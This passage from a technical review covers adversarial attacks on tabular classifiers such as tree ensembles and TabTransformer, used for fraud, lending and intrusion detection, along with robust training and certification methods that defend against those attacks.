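Basuki and Kurniasih (2026) argue in *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection* that attention makes a network harder to fool. Attention relates a row's features to each other, so they reason that altering one feature should affect the prediction less. In support, they cite *TabAttackBench*'s finding that attacks need larger budgets against transformers.

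Their own experiment gives little support to this idea. They trained a generative network to produce records of three rare kinds of intrusion near the boundary between classes, and used these records both as extra training data and as the attack. Without the extra data, all five types of model, including TabTransformer, failed completely on the generated records. With it, nearly all did at least as well on them as on real records. As in the credit study, the models had learned to recognise the output of a particular attack. Basuki and Kurniasih recommend testing against an independent one. The generated records are new rows rather than altered versions of real intrusions, so this was not an evasion attack in the usual sense.

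Basuki and Kurniasih also compare how much each model improved on the generated records. For botnet traffic, TabTransformer's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 25% and a decision tree's by 4%. They take this as a sign that TabTransformer generalises better, but it started from an F1 of only 0.59, so it had much more room to improve. The plain network improved by 40%, which they suspect reflects memorisation. In a separate test with small random noise, TabTransformer wrongly flagged 1.5% to 2.9% of harmless traffic, while a random forest flagged none.

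TabularBench offers a better comparison, because its attack adapts to each network. Without any defence, robust accuracy was:

| Network | Uses attention | Loans | Phishing | Patients | Botnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | yes | 7.9% | 8.9% | 45.9% | 95.3% |
| TabNet | yes | 0.4% | 11.0% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| RLN | no | 0.0% | 10.8% | 60.9% | 94.1% |
| VIME | no | 2.4% | 49.5% | 50.3% | 40.8% |
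| STG | no | 53.6% | 58.0% | 63.8% | 95.3% |

STG, which does not use attention, matches or beats both attention-based networks on these four datasets. On malware it scores 93%, slightly behind TabTransformer at 94% and TabNet at 97%. In the credit study, the ordinary transformer caught 50.5% of defaults under DeepFool, compared with 56.2% for logistic regression and 75.1% for the plain network. In a second set of runs, the transformer did better than logistic regression but still worse than the plain network.

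The larger budgets in TabAttackBench may partly reflect weak attacks, such as the BIM runs whose steps were too large.

Attention does not give a consistent advantage after adversarial training either. The attention-based TabTransformer reaches 70.3% on loans, compared with 63.0% for RLN. The two are almost level on phishing, at 56.7% and 56.2%, and RLN is slightly ahead on the patient data, at 66.6% compared with 65.1%.

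## How are tree ensembles attacked and made robust?

Most of the adversarial training described so far relies on gradients, which are useless on a tree ensemble, but trees are easier to attack in other ways. Each leaf of a tree corresponds to a box, such as "income from 35,000 to 45,000 and housing status rents", and the tree gives every row in that box the same score. An attacker with a copy of a single tree can list the leaves that predict the other class, find the smallest change that moves the row into each leaf's box, and choose the smallest of these changes. With many trees, the attacker has to move the row into a combination of boxes whose scores together give the other class, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

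### Exact attacks

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, search these combinations with an integer program, which is a set of linear conditions on variables, some of them restricted to whole numbers, and a quantity to minimise. Take an invented ensemble of two trees that approves a loan if the two scores add up to more than zero:

| Tree | Leaf | Score |
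|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income below 45,000 | −2 |
| 1 | Income of 45,000 or more | +1 |
| 2 | Rents, income below 60,000 | −1.5 |
| 2 | Rents, income of 60,000 or more | +2 |
| 2 | Does not rent | +1.5 |

An applicant who rents and earns 40,000 scores −3.5. The program has a yes-or-no variable for each question the trees ask (is income below 45,000, is it below 60,000, does the applicant rent?) and another variable for each leaf. It then imposes three conditions:

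- The answers are consistent, so an income below 45,000 is also below 60,000.
- Each tree has exactly one active leaf, and that leaf agrees with the answers.
- The scores of the active leaves add up to more than zero.

A solver looks for the smallest change that meets all three conditions. Claiming an income of 60,000 works, with a score of 3, and so does claiming an income of 45,000 and a different housing status, with a score of 2.5. The first option changes only one feature, while the second exaggerates income less, so which one is the nearest adversarial example depends on how distance is measured. The program can minimise the l0, l1, l2 or l-infinity norm, or a weighted count of changed features.

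Categorical features are easy to include in this program. Kantchelian and colleagues add a constraint that exactly one column in each one-hot group equals 1. Since the program minimises a weighted sum, an evaluator could also use the entries of a cost matrix as weights to find the attack with the smallest total on a row of mixed feature types.

If the solver proves that no solution exists within the budget, no attack can succeed, so this method measures robust accuracy exactly, but it can be slow. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even finding any row that an ensemble approves is NP-complete. Their proof encodes a logic puzzle as an ensemble. Each tree checks one condition and gives a large negative score if it fails, so the ensemble approves a row only if all the conditions hold. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) note in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* that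 the program can take up to an hour to produce one adversarial example.

Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven kinds of model that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. Boosted trees and random forests were among the most accurate models and the easiest to fool under all four norms. The comparison with the neural network is slightly unfair to the trees, because they faced an exact attack while the network faced only a gradient attack, which may miss the smallest change that fools it. But the linear models also faced an exact attack and were still harder to fool than the trees.

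### Faster attacks

Several attacks run faster but lose the guarantee. The approximate attack by Kantchelian and colleagues changes one feature at a time. It walks down each tree, following every branch the row could reach by changing at most one feature, and records which change leads to which leaf. It then adds up each change's effect across all trees, makes the best change and repeats. Like other greedy searches, it can miss changes that only work together.

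Papernot and colleagues' attack on single trees starts from the row's leaf, looks for a nearby leaf with a different class, and changes the features on the path between them. Cheng and colleagues' attack needs only the predicted label. It picks a direction, uses bisection to measure how far the row must move before the label changes, and adjusts the direction to shorten that distance. The distance usually varies smoothly with the direction, even though the trees' output does not.

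Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, compared these attacks with the exact one on ordinary models. The table shows the average l-infinity size of the changes each attack found, with features scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

| Model and data | Exact | Cheng | Papernot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree, breast cancer | 0.173 | 0.189 | 0.368 |
| Single tree, diabetes | 0.060 | 0.065 | 0.206 |
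| Boosted trees, genome sequences | 0.034 | 0.053 | – |
| Boosted trees, handwritten digits | 0.064 | 0.168 | – |

Cheng's attack comes close to finding the smallest input change that alters a single tree's prediction, but on the boosted digit model it overestimates that minimum by a factor of 2.6, making the model look more robust than it is. The exact attack timed out on two larger models, with 100 and 300 trees, so researchers may have only an overestimate for ensembles of that size.

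An adversarial example for one tree may not fool another. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) applied Kantchelian and colleagues' attack to the best tree for each of six datasets, then tested the altered rows on other trees that fit the data almost as well. Trees that differed more from the attacked one tended to classify more of these rows correctly, with a correlation above 0.7 on four datasets. The paper treats this as a benefit for robustness, but this result only shows that the examples transfer poorly, and an attacker who knew which tree was in use would attack that tree directly.

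### Retraining on altered rows

The simplest defence is to add adversarial examples to the training data. Kantchelian and colleagues did this in every round of boosting, generating more than 11 million examples with their fast attack, which they limited to changing 28 of 784 pixels. The resulting model was much harder than the original to fool by changing a few pixels, but easier to fool under the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because boosting never revises earlier trees, so the first ones remain as vulnerable as they were early in training.

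*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested a similar defence on cybersecurity data. It used Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's scores, to create altered rows equal in number to a quarter of the training set. After retraining with these rows added, an XGBoost model had 32% accuracy under the same attack at a budget of 0.167, but only 7% at 0.3. A random forest for detecting phishing became less robust to moderate changes. This kind of retraining therefore gives inconsistent protection, even against the attack used to create the added rows.

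### Scoring a split by its worst case

Chen, Zhang and colleagues instead change how a tree chooses its thresholds. Suppose six past applicants had these incomes, and each could have misstated income by up to 5,000 in either direction:

| Income | 20,000 | 24,000 | 38,000 | 44,000 | 60,000 | 65,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | default | default | default | repaid | repaid | repaid |

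An ordinary tree splits at 41,000, halfway between the third and fourth applicants, and classifies all six correctly. But the applicant with 38,000 can claim 43,000, and the one with 44,000 can claim 39,000, so both can cross the threshold, leaving only four correct in the worst case. Robust splitting uses 52,000 instead. This misclassifies the applicant with 44,000, but nobody can cross the threshold, so five are correct with or without an attack.

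Real trees score splits by information gain or reduction in loss rather than by accuracy, which makes the worst case harder to find. Each row near the threshold could end up on either side, so 30 such rows allow about a billion arrangements. For boosted trees, Chen, Zhang and colleagues check only four arrangements and take the lowest score as the worst case: leave the rows alone, move them all left, move them all right, or swap the two sides. Chen, Wang and colleagues instead place the rows one at a time, each on the side that makes the split worse. This found a worse arrangement in 88% to nearly 100% of the splits they checked, depending on the dataset. Attackers then needed changes 1.25 times as large to fool boosted trees and 1.7 times as large to fool random forests, averaged over four datasets.

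Such gains can be misleading. On an engine-misfire dataset, the average change needed to fool one of those forests was double that for the older method, and accuracy was still 92%. But 90.5% of the test rows belong to one class, and the forest rarely predicted the other. Its AUC was only 0.75. Like some of the collapsed networks in TabularBench, it was hard to fool partly because it predicted the same class for most rows.

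Both groups consider only thresholds halfway between neighbouring rows. In the loan example, this excludes the threshold 43,500, which classifies all six applicants correctly without an attack and five in the worst case. Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, also test thresholds at the edge of each row's range. They calculate the worst arrangement with a formula, and let the defender specify which class attacks and in which direction each feature can move. If only future defaulters lie about income, and only upwards, the split at 43,500 still classifies all six correctly.

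### Bounding the whole ensemble

Robust splitting considers each split separately and gives no guarantee for the finished ensemble. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, train the ensemble to minimize a bound on the damage an attacker can do to all the trees together. For each tree, they find the worst leaf the row can reach within the attacker's budget, then add up the scores of these leaves. The true worst case cannot be worse than this sum.

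The lowest score an attacker can reach may be higher than the bound given by adding up each tree's worst leaf, because those leaves may require contradictory changes. Suppose an applicant earns 40,000 and can claim anything from 35,000 to 45,000. One tree adds 0.5 to the score for rejection if income is below 43,000 and subtracts 0.2 otherwise. Another adds 0.4 if income is above 37,000 and subtracts 0.3 otherwise. The bound is −0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5, which suggests that the applicant could be approved. But no income is both above 43,000 and below 37,000. The lowest score the applicant can reach is 0.2, so the ensemble still rejects the application.

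During training, each new tree has to reduce the loss computed from this bound. For stumps, which are trees with a single split, the worst case can even be exact, because the features can be treated separately under the l-infinity norm. The table shows accuracy for boosted trees before and after an exact attack on three datasets without images:

| Training | Breast cancer, budget 0.3 | Diabetes, budget 0.05 | Genome sequences, budget 0.025 |
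|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3% → 19.0% | 77.3% → 44.8% | 96.6% → 62.4% |
| On adversarial examples | 100% → 73.0% | 73.4% → 53.2% | 89.1% → 75.2% |
| Robust splitting | 99.3% → 86.9% | 77.9% → 59.7% | 89.8% → 75.8% |
| Upper bound | 99.3% → 93.4% | 72.7% → 64.3% | 93.1% → 78.7% |

Training on the bound gives the best robust accuracy on all three datasets and on the five image datasets in the comparison. Andriushchenko and Hein argue that adversarial examples show only some of the harm an attacker could do, so a model can reduce that harm and remain vulnerable to the rest. The bound covers all the harm an attacker could do. Its drawback is training time, which can grow with the square of the number of rows.

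These tests provide little evidence about robustness in fraud detection or lending. Kireev and colleagues object that patients have no reason to cheat a breast cancer classifier, and that its features come from images taken by doctors. In addition, Andriushchenko and Hein's paper concentrates on continuous features.

### Limited budgets and unequal costs

An l-infinity budget suits trees, because a change to one feature does not affect what the attacker can do to the others. Under an l1 or l2 budget, changes compete. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, extend the training method of Andriushchenko and Hein to such budgets by tracking what each row has left as it moves down a tree:

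remaining budget = ( εᵖ − Σ |xⱼ − bⱼ|ᵖ )^(1/p),

where the sum covers the thresholds bⱼ that the row had to cross to get this far. With an l1 budget of 0.1 and incomes scaled from a range of 200,000, crossing from 38,000 to 44,000 uses 0.03. That leaves 0.07 for everything else.

On the breast cancer data, with an l1 budget of 1, boosted stumps had 4% accuracy under an exact attack after ordinary training, 1% after l-infinity training and 64% after l1 training. Their accuracy without an attack was 99%, 96% and 99%, respectively. For deeper trees, robust training raised accuracy under attack from 1% to 53%, but it reduced accuracy without an attack more than it did for stumps, from 99% to 90%.

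Chen, Wang and colleagues keep the independent ranges but set each one according to the attacker's costs. They rate the cost of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high, and allow larger changes where the cost is lower. A feature's value x can then move anywhere in [x − l, x + h], where l and h differ between features. For spam links on Twitter, for example, they judge that it is expensive for spammers to reduce the geographical distance covered by a chain of redirections, and almost free to increase it.

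Nineteen models, each with different ranges, were trained on about 296,000 links. The best was 10.6 times as costly to evade as a model trained in the ordinary way. That figure depends on the defender's estimates, because the attack used to measure it calculates costs from the same ranges. Wider ranges generally reduced accuracy and increased false alarms, and they did not always make the model more robust.

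### Why categories need a different method

All these methods rely on the fact that only rows near a threshold can cross it. A split on a categorical feature has no threshold. It divides rows by whether a value, such as an email domain, belongs to a certain set, so a row can cross if the attacker can afford at least one value on the other side.

One-hot encoding restores a threshold, usually at 0.5, but doesn't give a useful measure of how close two categories are. The permitted range around a 0 either extends past 0.5, so that any row can acquire that category, or stops short of it, so that none can. Separate ranges for each column help a little, since they can rule out a new rr.com address while allowing a new yahoo.com one. But they don't enforce that a row must leave one category to join another, or that several changes must share a budget.

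A tree could also choose the set of categories directly. With two classes, ordinary trees have a shortcut that avoids testing every set. Vos and Verwer found no equivalent for robust trees, so they test every way of dividing the categories into two groups. Ten categories give 511 divisions, and 60 email domains would give about 6 × 10¹⁷. *Treant (2019)*, a method that directly minimises a tree's loss under attack, describes the attacker by rules with costs and a total budget. Chen, Wang and colleagues say that such rules can accurately represent changes of category, but training must work through combinations of rules. According to Vos and Verwer, the running time can double with every added rule.

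The shortcut probably fails because the best grouping depends on the cost of switching between categories as well as each category's fraud rate. If a fraudster can replace a yahoo.com address with a hotmail.com one for $0.12, a split that separates the two gives little protection, however different their fraud rates are. A robust tree would do better to group them together.

### Learning which categories to merge

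Kireev and colleagues reach this result indirectly. They first divide numeric features into ten bins, so that every feature is categorical. They then train a neural network's embeddings to resist attack, merge the embeddings that end up close together, and give the merged embeddings to an ordinary tree ensemble.

The attack they use in training, Cat-PGD, replaces each one-hot vector with non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The set of all such vectors is called a simplex. After each gradient step, the attack has to return the row to this set and to the attacker's budget. Suppose a fraudster with $10 has a yahoo.com address, an earthlink.net address costs $50, and an rr.com address is unavailable. If a gradient step gives (0.9, 0.5, −0.1) for the three domains, the attack proceeds as follows:

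1. Projecting onto the simplex gives (0.7, 0.3, 0), which costs 0.3 × 50 = $15.
2. Projecting onto the budget lowers the second value to 0.2, but the numbers now add up to only 0.9.
3. Dykstra's algorithm repeats both projections, with corrections carried over between them, and approaches (0.8, 0.2, 0). This is the nearest point that satisfies both conditions.

Cat-PGD, the training attack, is stronger than a real fraudster because it can buy a fraction of a category, such as a fifth of an email address. It is still more realistic than the earlier version by Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, which did not require the fractions assigned to a feature's categories to add up to 1. Networks trained with Cat-PGD had higher clean and robust accuracy than networks trained with the earlier version in every setting tested.

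The next step is to make the embeddings robust on their own, because the trees will not use the rest of the network. Write Q for the embeddings and θ for the network's other weights. The training problem is

minimise over Q the average of [ maximum over permitted x′ of L(Q, θ*(Q), x′, y) ],

where θ*(Q) stands for the weights that work best on *unaltered* rows. Training alternates between the two. For some steps it updates θ on ordinary data, then for some steps it attacks the rows with Cat-PGD and updates only Q. The later layers never learn to resist the attack, so any robustness has to come from the embeddings.

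A tree can place a threshold between two numbers however little they differ, so close embeddings alone do not make it robust. Kireev and colleagues therefore group each feature's embeddings that lie within a cut-off distance of each other and replace each group with its average. They then train a standard ensemble, such as a random forest or LightGBM, on the resulting numbers in the usual way.

They tested the parts separately with boosted stumps on the bank account applications. A higher merging setting merges more categories:

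| Embeddings | No merging | Setting 0.1 | Setting 0.15 | Setting 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating training | 74.9% → 48.3% | 71.9% → 61.4% | 71.6% → 70.9% | 68.1% → 67.7% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 74.3% → 48.3% | 71.8% → 55.1% | 70.8% → 53.3% | 70.8% → 53.4% |
| Random | 74.5% → 49.1% | 71.7% → 44.7% | 71.7% → 44.7% | 68.8% → 47.3% |

Robust embeddings do not help the stumps without merging, and merging random embeddings does not help either. The main results for this model match those for a setting of 0.2, although 0.15 gives better accuracy both with and without an attack.

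### Results on fraud data

The main experiments used card transactions from IEEE-CIS, the bank account applications, and a set of simulated card payments. Half the rows in each were fraudulent, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows accuracy before and after the cost-aware graph search described earlier:

| Data, budget and model | Ordinary training | Robust embeddings |
|---|---|---|
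| IEEE-CIS, $10, LightGBM | 81.2% → 53.9% | 79.3% → 78.5% |
| IEEE-CIS, $10, random forest | 83.6% → 48.0% | 81.0% → 81.0% |
| IEEE-CIS, $10, CatBoost | 76.5% → 51.1% | 76.1% → 72.0% |
| Bank accounts, $1, LightGBM | 74.1% → 49.2% | 68.1% → 67.5% |
| Bank accounts, $1, random forest | 72.3% → 42.8% | 65.8% → 65.8% |
| Bank accounts, $1, CatBoost | 74.4% → 48.2% | 67.2% → 67.2% |
| Simulated payments, $100, LightGBM | 83.1% → 69.9% | 79.6% → 72.5% |
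| Simulated payments, $100, random forest | 78.0% → 55.2% | 73.4% → 66.7% |
| Simulated payments, $100, CatBoost | 83.3% → 71.7% | 79.7% → 71.9% |

On IEEE-CIS, LightGBM gains 24.6 percentage points of robust accuracy and loses 1.9 points of clean accuracy. It also beats a TabNet trained directly with Cat-PGD (74.9% accuracy before the attack and 72.6% after it). On the bank account data, the three ensembles lose 6 to 7 points of clean accuracy, but using embeddings from another network, FT-Transformer, reduces LightGBM's loss to 2.7 points. On the simulated payments, CatBoost loses 3.6 points of clean accuracy and gains only 0.2 points of robust accuracy.

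The older methods do worse. A random forest trained with the robust splitting of Chen, Zhang and colleagues has 69.0% accuracy on IEEE-CIS, with or without an attack. Stumps trained with the l1 method of Wang, Zhang and colleagues fall from 52.4% to 11.1% under attack, while stumps with robust embeddings stay at 66.3%. The l1 comparison is a weak test of the new method because a baseline with 52.4% clean accuracy has learned almost nothing. The l1 method was also slow to train on IEEE-CIS, taking 233 minutes, compared with less than 10 for the embeddings and stumps together. On the smaller bank account problem, it took 5 minutes, compared with 3.2.

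### Would dropping the features work as well?

Merging embeddings appears to keep the trees from using differences that an attacker can cheaply change. If hotmail.com and yahoo.com share an embedding, switching between them doesn't change any tree's output. An earthlink.net address costs more than the $10 budget, so it can keep its own embedding.

In several cases, such as the random forests on IEEE-CIS and the bank account data, the attack does not change accuracy. A model that ignored every changeable feature would also be unaffected. Kireev and colleagues do not test that baseline, so their results do not show how much the embeddings add to it. The earlier study by Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso did test it on IEEE-CIS, where removing the changeable features lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points. This suggests the embeddings keep some useful information, but the two studies used different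 models and prices.

A fairer baseline would use the cost matrix directly. A fraudster with $10 cannot buy a stolen card, so the defender can keep the card brand, drop the device type and merge only the email domains that cost $10 or less. An ordinary tree ensemble trained on the result, with no neural network, would resist all the changes that the merging covers.

Merging by hand is harder when cheap changes form chains. In the simulated payments, a fraudster can move a purchase to another city for $0.10 per kilometre, so $100 covers 1,000 kilometres. A defender who merged every pair of cities within that distance might end up with a whole continent in one group. If the defender stops earlier, some neighbouring cities stay in different groups, and a fraudster near a boundary can still move a purchase across it. The clustering by Kireev and colleagues has the same problem, which may be why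 the attack still lowers accuracy by 7 to 8 points on this dataset.

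## Can robustness be proved when features are mixed?

Kireev and colleagues measured robust accuracy with one attack, a graph search. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* that when one technique fails to find an adversarial example, another may still find one.

A certificate avoids this problem because it proves that every row in a stated region around the original gets the same prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test rows that the model classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists. It is a lower limit on accuracy against the best possible attacker. A row without a certificate may still be safe, because most methods can't certify every row that is robust.

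The integer program for tree ensembles gives exact certificates but can be very slow, and the faster bounds for trees were built for numeric features. Other methods handle categorical features directly.

### Adding noise to categories

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier because it uses only the classifier's predictions. It makes many randomly altered copies of a row, classifies each with the original model, and returns the class with the most votes. The robustness certificate applies to this voting procedure, not to the original model.

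Lee and colleagues adapted smoothing to discrete features. Each feature keeps its value with a fixed probability and otherwise takes one of its other values, all equally likely. Suppose that housing status has four values (rents, owns, lives with parents, other), that the noise keeps the true value with probability 0.7, and that each other value has probability 0.1. An applicant rents, and 95% of the noisy copies lead to a rejection. If the applicant falsely claims to own a home, the same noisy copies can still occur, but with different probabilities:

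| Housing status in the noisy copy | Applicant states "rents" | Applicant states "owns" |
|---|---|---|
| Rents | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Owns | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Lives with parents, or other | 0.2 | 0.2 |

No copy becomes more than seven times as likely. The share of votes for approval can therefore grow from 5% to at most 35%, which happens if all the approval votes come from copies with the value "owns". At least 65% of the votes are still for rejection, so the prediction is certified against any false housing status.

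For a vote share p of at least 0.9, the share after one change is at least

1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.3 + 7(p − 0.9).

This exceeds one half when p is above 1 − 0.5/7, or about 0.929. If a second feature has four values and the same noise, certifying two simultaneous changes requires a p of about 0.989, and certifying three requires 0.996.

More noise lowers these thresholds. If each value is kept with probability 0.4 and replaced by each of the other three with probability 0.2, proving robustness to one change requires a share of only 0.70, and proving it for two requires 0.78. But the model then has to classify applicants whose housing status is wrong 60% of the time.

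Features with many values make this trade-off worse. With 5,000 email domains and a 0.7 chance of keeping the true one, a particular false domain is about 11,700 times as likely to appear in a copy if the applicant claims it. A certificate then requires a vote share of 99.996%. Lee and colleagues estimate the share for neural networks from 100,000 copies and use a lower limit that holds with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, that limit is only 99.993%, so no applicant could get a certificate. Lowering the chance of keeping the true domain to 0.2 reduces the required share to 70%, but the model then gets very little information from the domain.

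The bound is also pessimistic, because it has to hold for every classifier with the same vote share. Lee and colleagues checked this on black-and-white images of handwritten digits, where they could test every change of one or two pixels:

| Changed pixels | Certified accuracy | Accuracy by exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 77.4% | 92.6% |

In *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) made such certificates much faster to compute. The method of Lee and colleagues groups noisy copies by how much more or less likely the attack makes them, which gives up to (d + 1)² groups for d features. Features with the same value in the original and attacked rows do not affect this likelihood ratio, so Bojchevski and colleagues need only 2r + 1 groups when r features change, regardless of the total number of features or categories.

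These certificates also allow different noise for zeros and other values, which helps when most entries are 0. In one test, a graph neural network classified documents in a citation network by their words and links. When the noise changed each word entry with probability 0.1, the certificates covered two added or deleted words on average. When it deleted words with probability 0.6 and added them with probability 0.01, the certificates covered an average of 10.0 deletions or 3.4 additions.

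This method can set separate limits for adding and deleting, unlike the symmetric distances discussed earlier. It can also give groups of features their own noise and limits, so a lender could allow more changes to features that are easy to change than to those that are hard to change. However, the computation grows quickly with the number of groups. The experiments in these two papers used images, molecules and graphs, so they do not show how large the certificates would be for a loan table.

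### Exact votes for ensembles of stumps

Sampling is unnecessary if the model is simple enough that the vote can be calculated exactly. Horváth, Müller and colleagues do this for averages of decision stumps, which are trees with a single split, in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022). Their method adds noise only to numeric features and handles categorical features with a worst-case calculation.

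Consider an invented model that scores an applicant's risk of default. It adds three scores and rejects the application if the total exceeds 1.5:

- Income adds 0.8 if it is below 50,000 and 0.3 otherwise.
- Loan amount adds 0.7 if it is above 8,000 and 0.2 otherwise.
- Housing status adds 0.6 for renting, 0.3 for owning and 0.7 for living with parents.

The applicant earns 40,000, wants to borrow 10,000 and rents. Assume that incomes are scaled from a range of 200,000 and loans from a range of 40,000, and that the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation σ of 0.05. That is 10,000 for income and 2,000 for the loan, so each feature stays on its side of the threshold with probability 0.841. Because the noise is independent, these probabilities can be multiplied:

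| Noisy numeric features | Probability | Total if renting | Total if owning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither crosses its threshold | 0.708 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| One crosses | 0.267 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Both cross | 0.025 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The vote for rejection is 97.5% if the applicant states "rents" and 70.8% if the applicant states "owns". For normal noise, a vote share p certifies every numeric change with an l2 size below

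R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With the true housing status, R is 0.098, which covers overstating income by up to about 19,600 if nothing else changes. With the worst false housing status, R is 0.027, or about 5,500 of income. This second result is a joint certificate: no false housing status combined with a numeric change smaller than 0.027 gets the loan approved.

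A real model may use hundreds of stumps, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Horváth and colleagues keep the calculation manageable with dynamic programming:

1. Combine all stumps on the same feature into one function of that feature.
2. Round each stump's score, typically to a multiple of 0.01, so that many combinations share the same total.
3. Start with a total of 0 and probability 1.
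4. For each feature, add each of its possible scores to each existing total, multiply the probabilities, and merge equal totals.

For categorical features, the method calculates how far a false value of each feature could shift the total score, then adds up the largest shifts the budget allows. This is exact because the model adds a separate score for each categorical feature. The certificates are deterministic, so they need no confidence level. On an image task, the calculation took about 1.2 seconds for about 2,000 images and more than 500 stumps.

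On numeric data, the certificates covered more examples than those of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, whose l1 training appeared in the previous section. Certified accuracy rose from 64.2% to 83.9% on the breast cancer data at an l1 radius of 1, and from 68.2% to 72.1% on the diabetes data at a radius of 0.05.

Horváth and colleagues tested joint certificates on the Adult dataset, which has 8 categorical features, and on a credit dataset with 7. They report balanced certified accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight. The table also includes models that use only one kind of feature. Numeric changes don't affect a model without numeric features, so its balanced certified accuracy is the same at every l2 radius.

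| Features used | Changed categories | Adult, l2 radius 0 | 0.25 | 1.0 | Credit, l2 radius 0 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 0 | 77.5% | 73.9% | 48.7% | 74.1% | 70.3% | 57.1% |
| Both kinds | 1 | 66.0% | 61.7% | 34.3% | 52.7% | 47.7% | 37.1% |
| Both kinds | 2 | 51.4% | 46.2% | 21.5% | 29.3% | 26.0% | 16.8% |
| Numeric only | any | 74.9% | 65.7% | 14.5% | 56.1% | 44.5% | 9.7% |
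| Categorical only | 0 | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 70.7% | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| Categorical only | 1 | 57.4% | 57.4% | 57.4% | 48.2% | 48.2% | 48.2% |

The row for one changed category at a radius of 0.25 covers an attacker who can change any one categorical feature to any other value and also change the numeric features by a combined l2 distance below 0.25. If only one numeric feature changes, this limits the change to less than a quarter of the feature's range after min-max scaling, or less than a quarter of its standard deviation after standardising.

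Horváth and colleagues emphasise that categorical features make the model more robust to numeric changes. At a radius of 1.0 on Adult, certified accuracy is 48.7% with categorical features and 14.5% without them. But a model using only categorical features reaches 76.6%, and loses less than a percentage point of accuracy without an attack. If the attacker can change one category but no numbers, the numeric-only model has the highest certified accuracy on both datasets. The joint model is most useful against an attacker who can change a little of both. On Adult, with one changed category and a radius of 0.25, its certified accuracy is 61.7%, above the categorical-only model's 57.4% but below the numeric-only model's 65.7%.

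A model that gives everyone the same answer has a balanced certified accuracy of 50% at any budget. On the credit data, the joint model barely exceeds 50% when an attacker can change one category, and falls below it when small numeric changes are also allowed. The joint model is still far more useful than a constant model when there is no attack, but its proofs cover too few applicants for a lender to rely on them.

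The method can handle single decision trees but not ensembles of deeper trees, such as typical XGBoost models. A deeper tree can combine several features in one path, so its output is no longer a sum of independent parts. Horváth and colleagues consider this limitation minor because such ensembles are more sensitive to changes measured by lp norms. However, a bank that already uses such an ensemble would have to replace it to get the certificate.

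### Dividing the features among voters

Another approach places no limit on how far a feature can change. In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) divide the features among several submodels and train each only on its own features. The submodels then vote, so a changed feature can affect only one vote.

If 15 of 21 submodels vote to reject an application and 6 vote to approve it, changing four votes still leaves a majority of 11 to 10. The decision is therefore certified against any change to any four features. In general, the number of features covered is half the vote gap between the two leading classes, rounded down, with an adjustment for ties. The guarantee also holds if the attacker altered the same features throughout the training data.

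Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method on two tabular tasks, predicting temperatures and house prices. They turned these regression problems into classification by counting a prediction as correct if it was within 3 °C or 15% of the true value. They compared it with randomised ablation, a form of smoothing that hides random features instead of changing them:

| Data and method | Median number of certified features | Accuracy without an attack |
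|---|---|---|
| Weather, divided features | 4 of 128 | 76.1% |
| Weather, divided features | 1 of 128 | 85.3% |
| Weather, randomised ablation | 1 of 128 | 75.2% |
| House prices, divided features | 3 of 352 | 65.5% |
| House prices, divided features | 1 of 352 | 84.6% |
| House prices, randomised ablation | 1 of 352 | 67.2% |

Accuracy falls because larger certificates require more submodels, each with less information. Dividing the features also prevents the model from learning how features in different groups interact. If income and loan amount go to different submodels, neither can detect that a loan is large relative to income. The method therefore works better on data with many features that carry overlapping information than on data with few features, such as a form with six fields.

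The count of certified features can also be misleading. The house price data describe each house by about 80 properties, so the 352 features are probably mostly one-hot columns. Changing a category alters two of these columns, and a random division will usually assign them to different submodels. A certificate for three columns would then cover only one change of category. Assigning all the columns of a one-hot group to the same submodel would fix this.

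The same precaution would help with related features. A false income also changes the loan-to-income ratio, so the two should go to the same submodel. If only four of the 21 submodels use any feature that the applicant can change, the applicant cannot overturn a vote of 15 to 6.

### When greedy search amounts to a proof

A failed attack proves something about a classifier's robustness if the search comes with a guarantee. Certifying a classifier on categorical inputs is NP-hard in general, but Bao, Han and colleagues prove in *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data* that an efficient greedy search is enough to certify any classifier that satisfies a mild smoothness condition.

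The weak submodularity ratio γ from the section on categorical attacks shows how such a proof can work. If greedy search achieves at least a share 1 − e^(−γ) of the largest possible gain, then

largest possible gain ≤ greedy gain / (1 − e^(−γ)).

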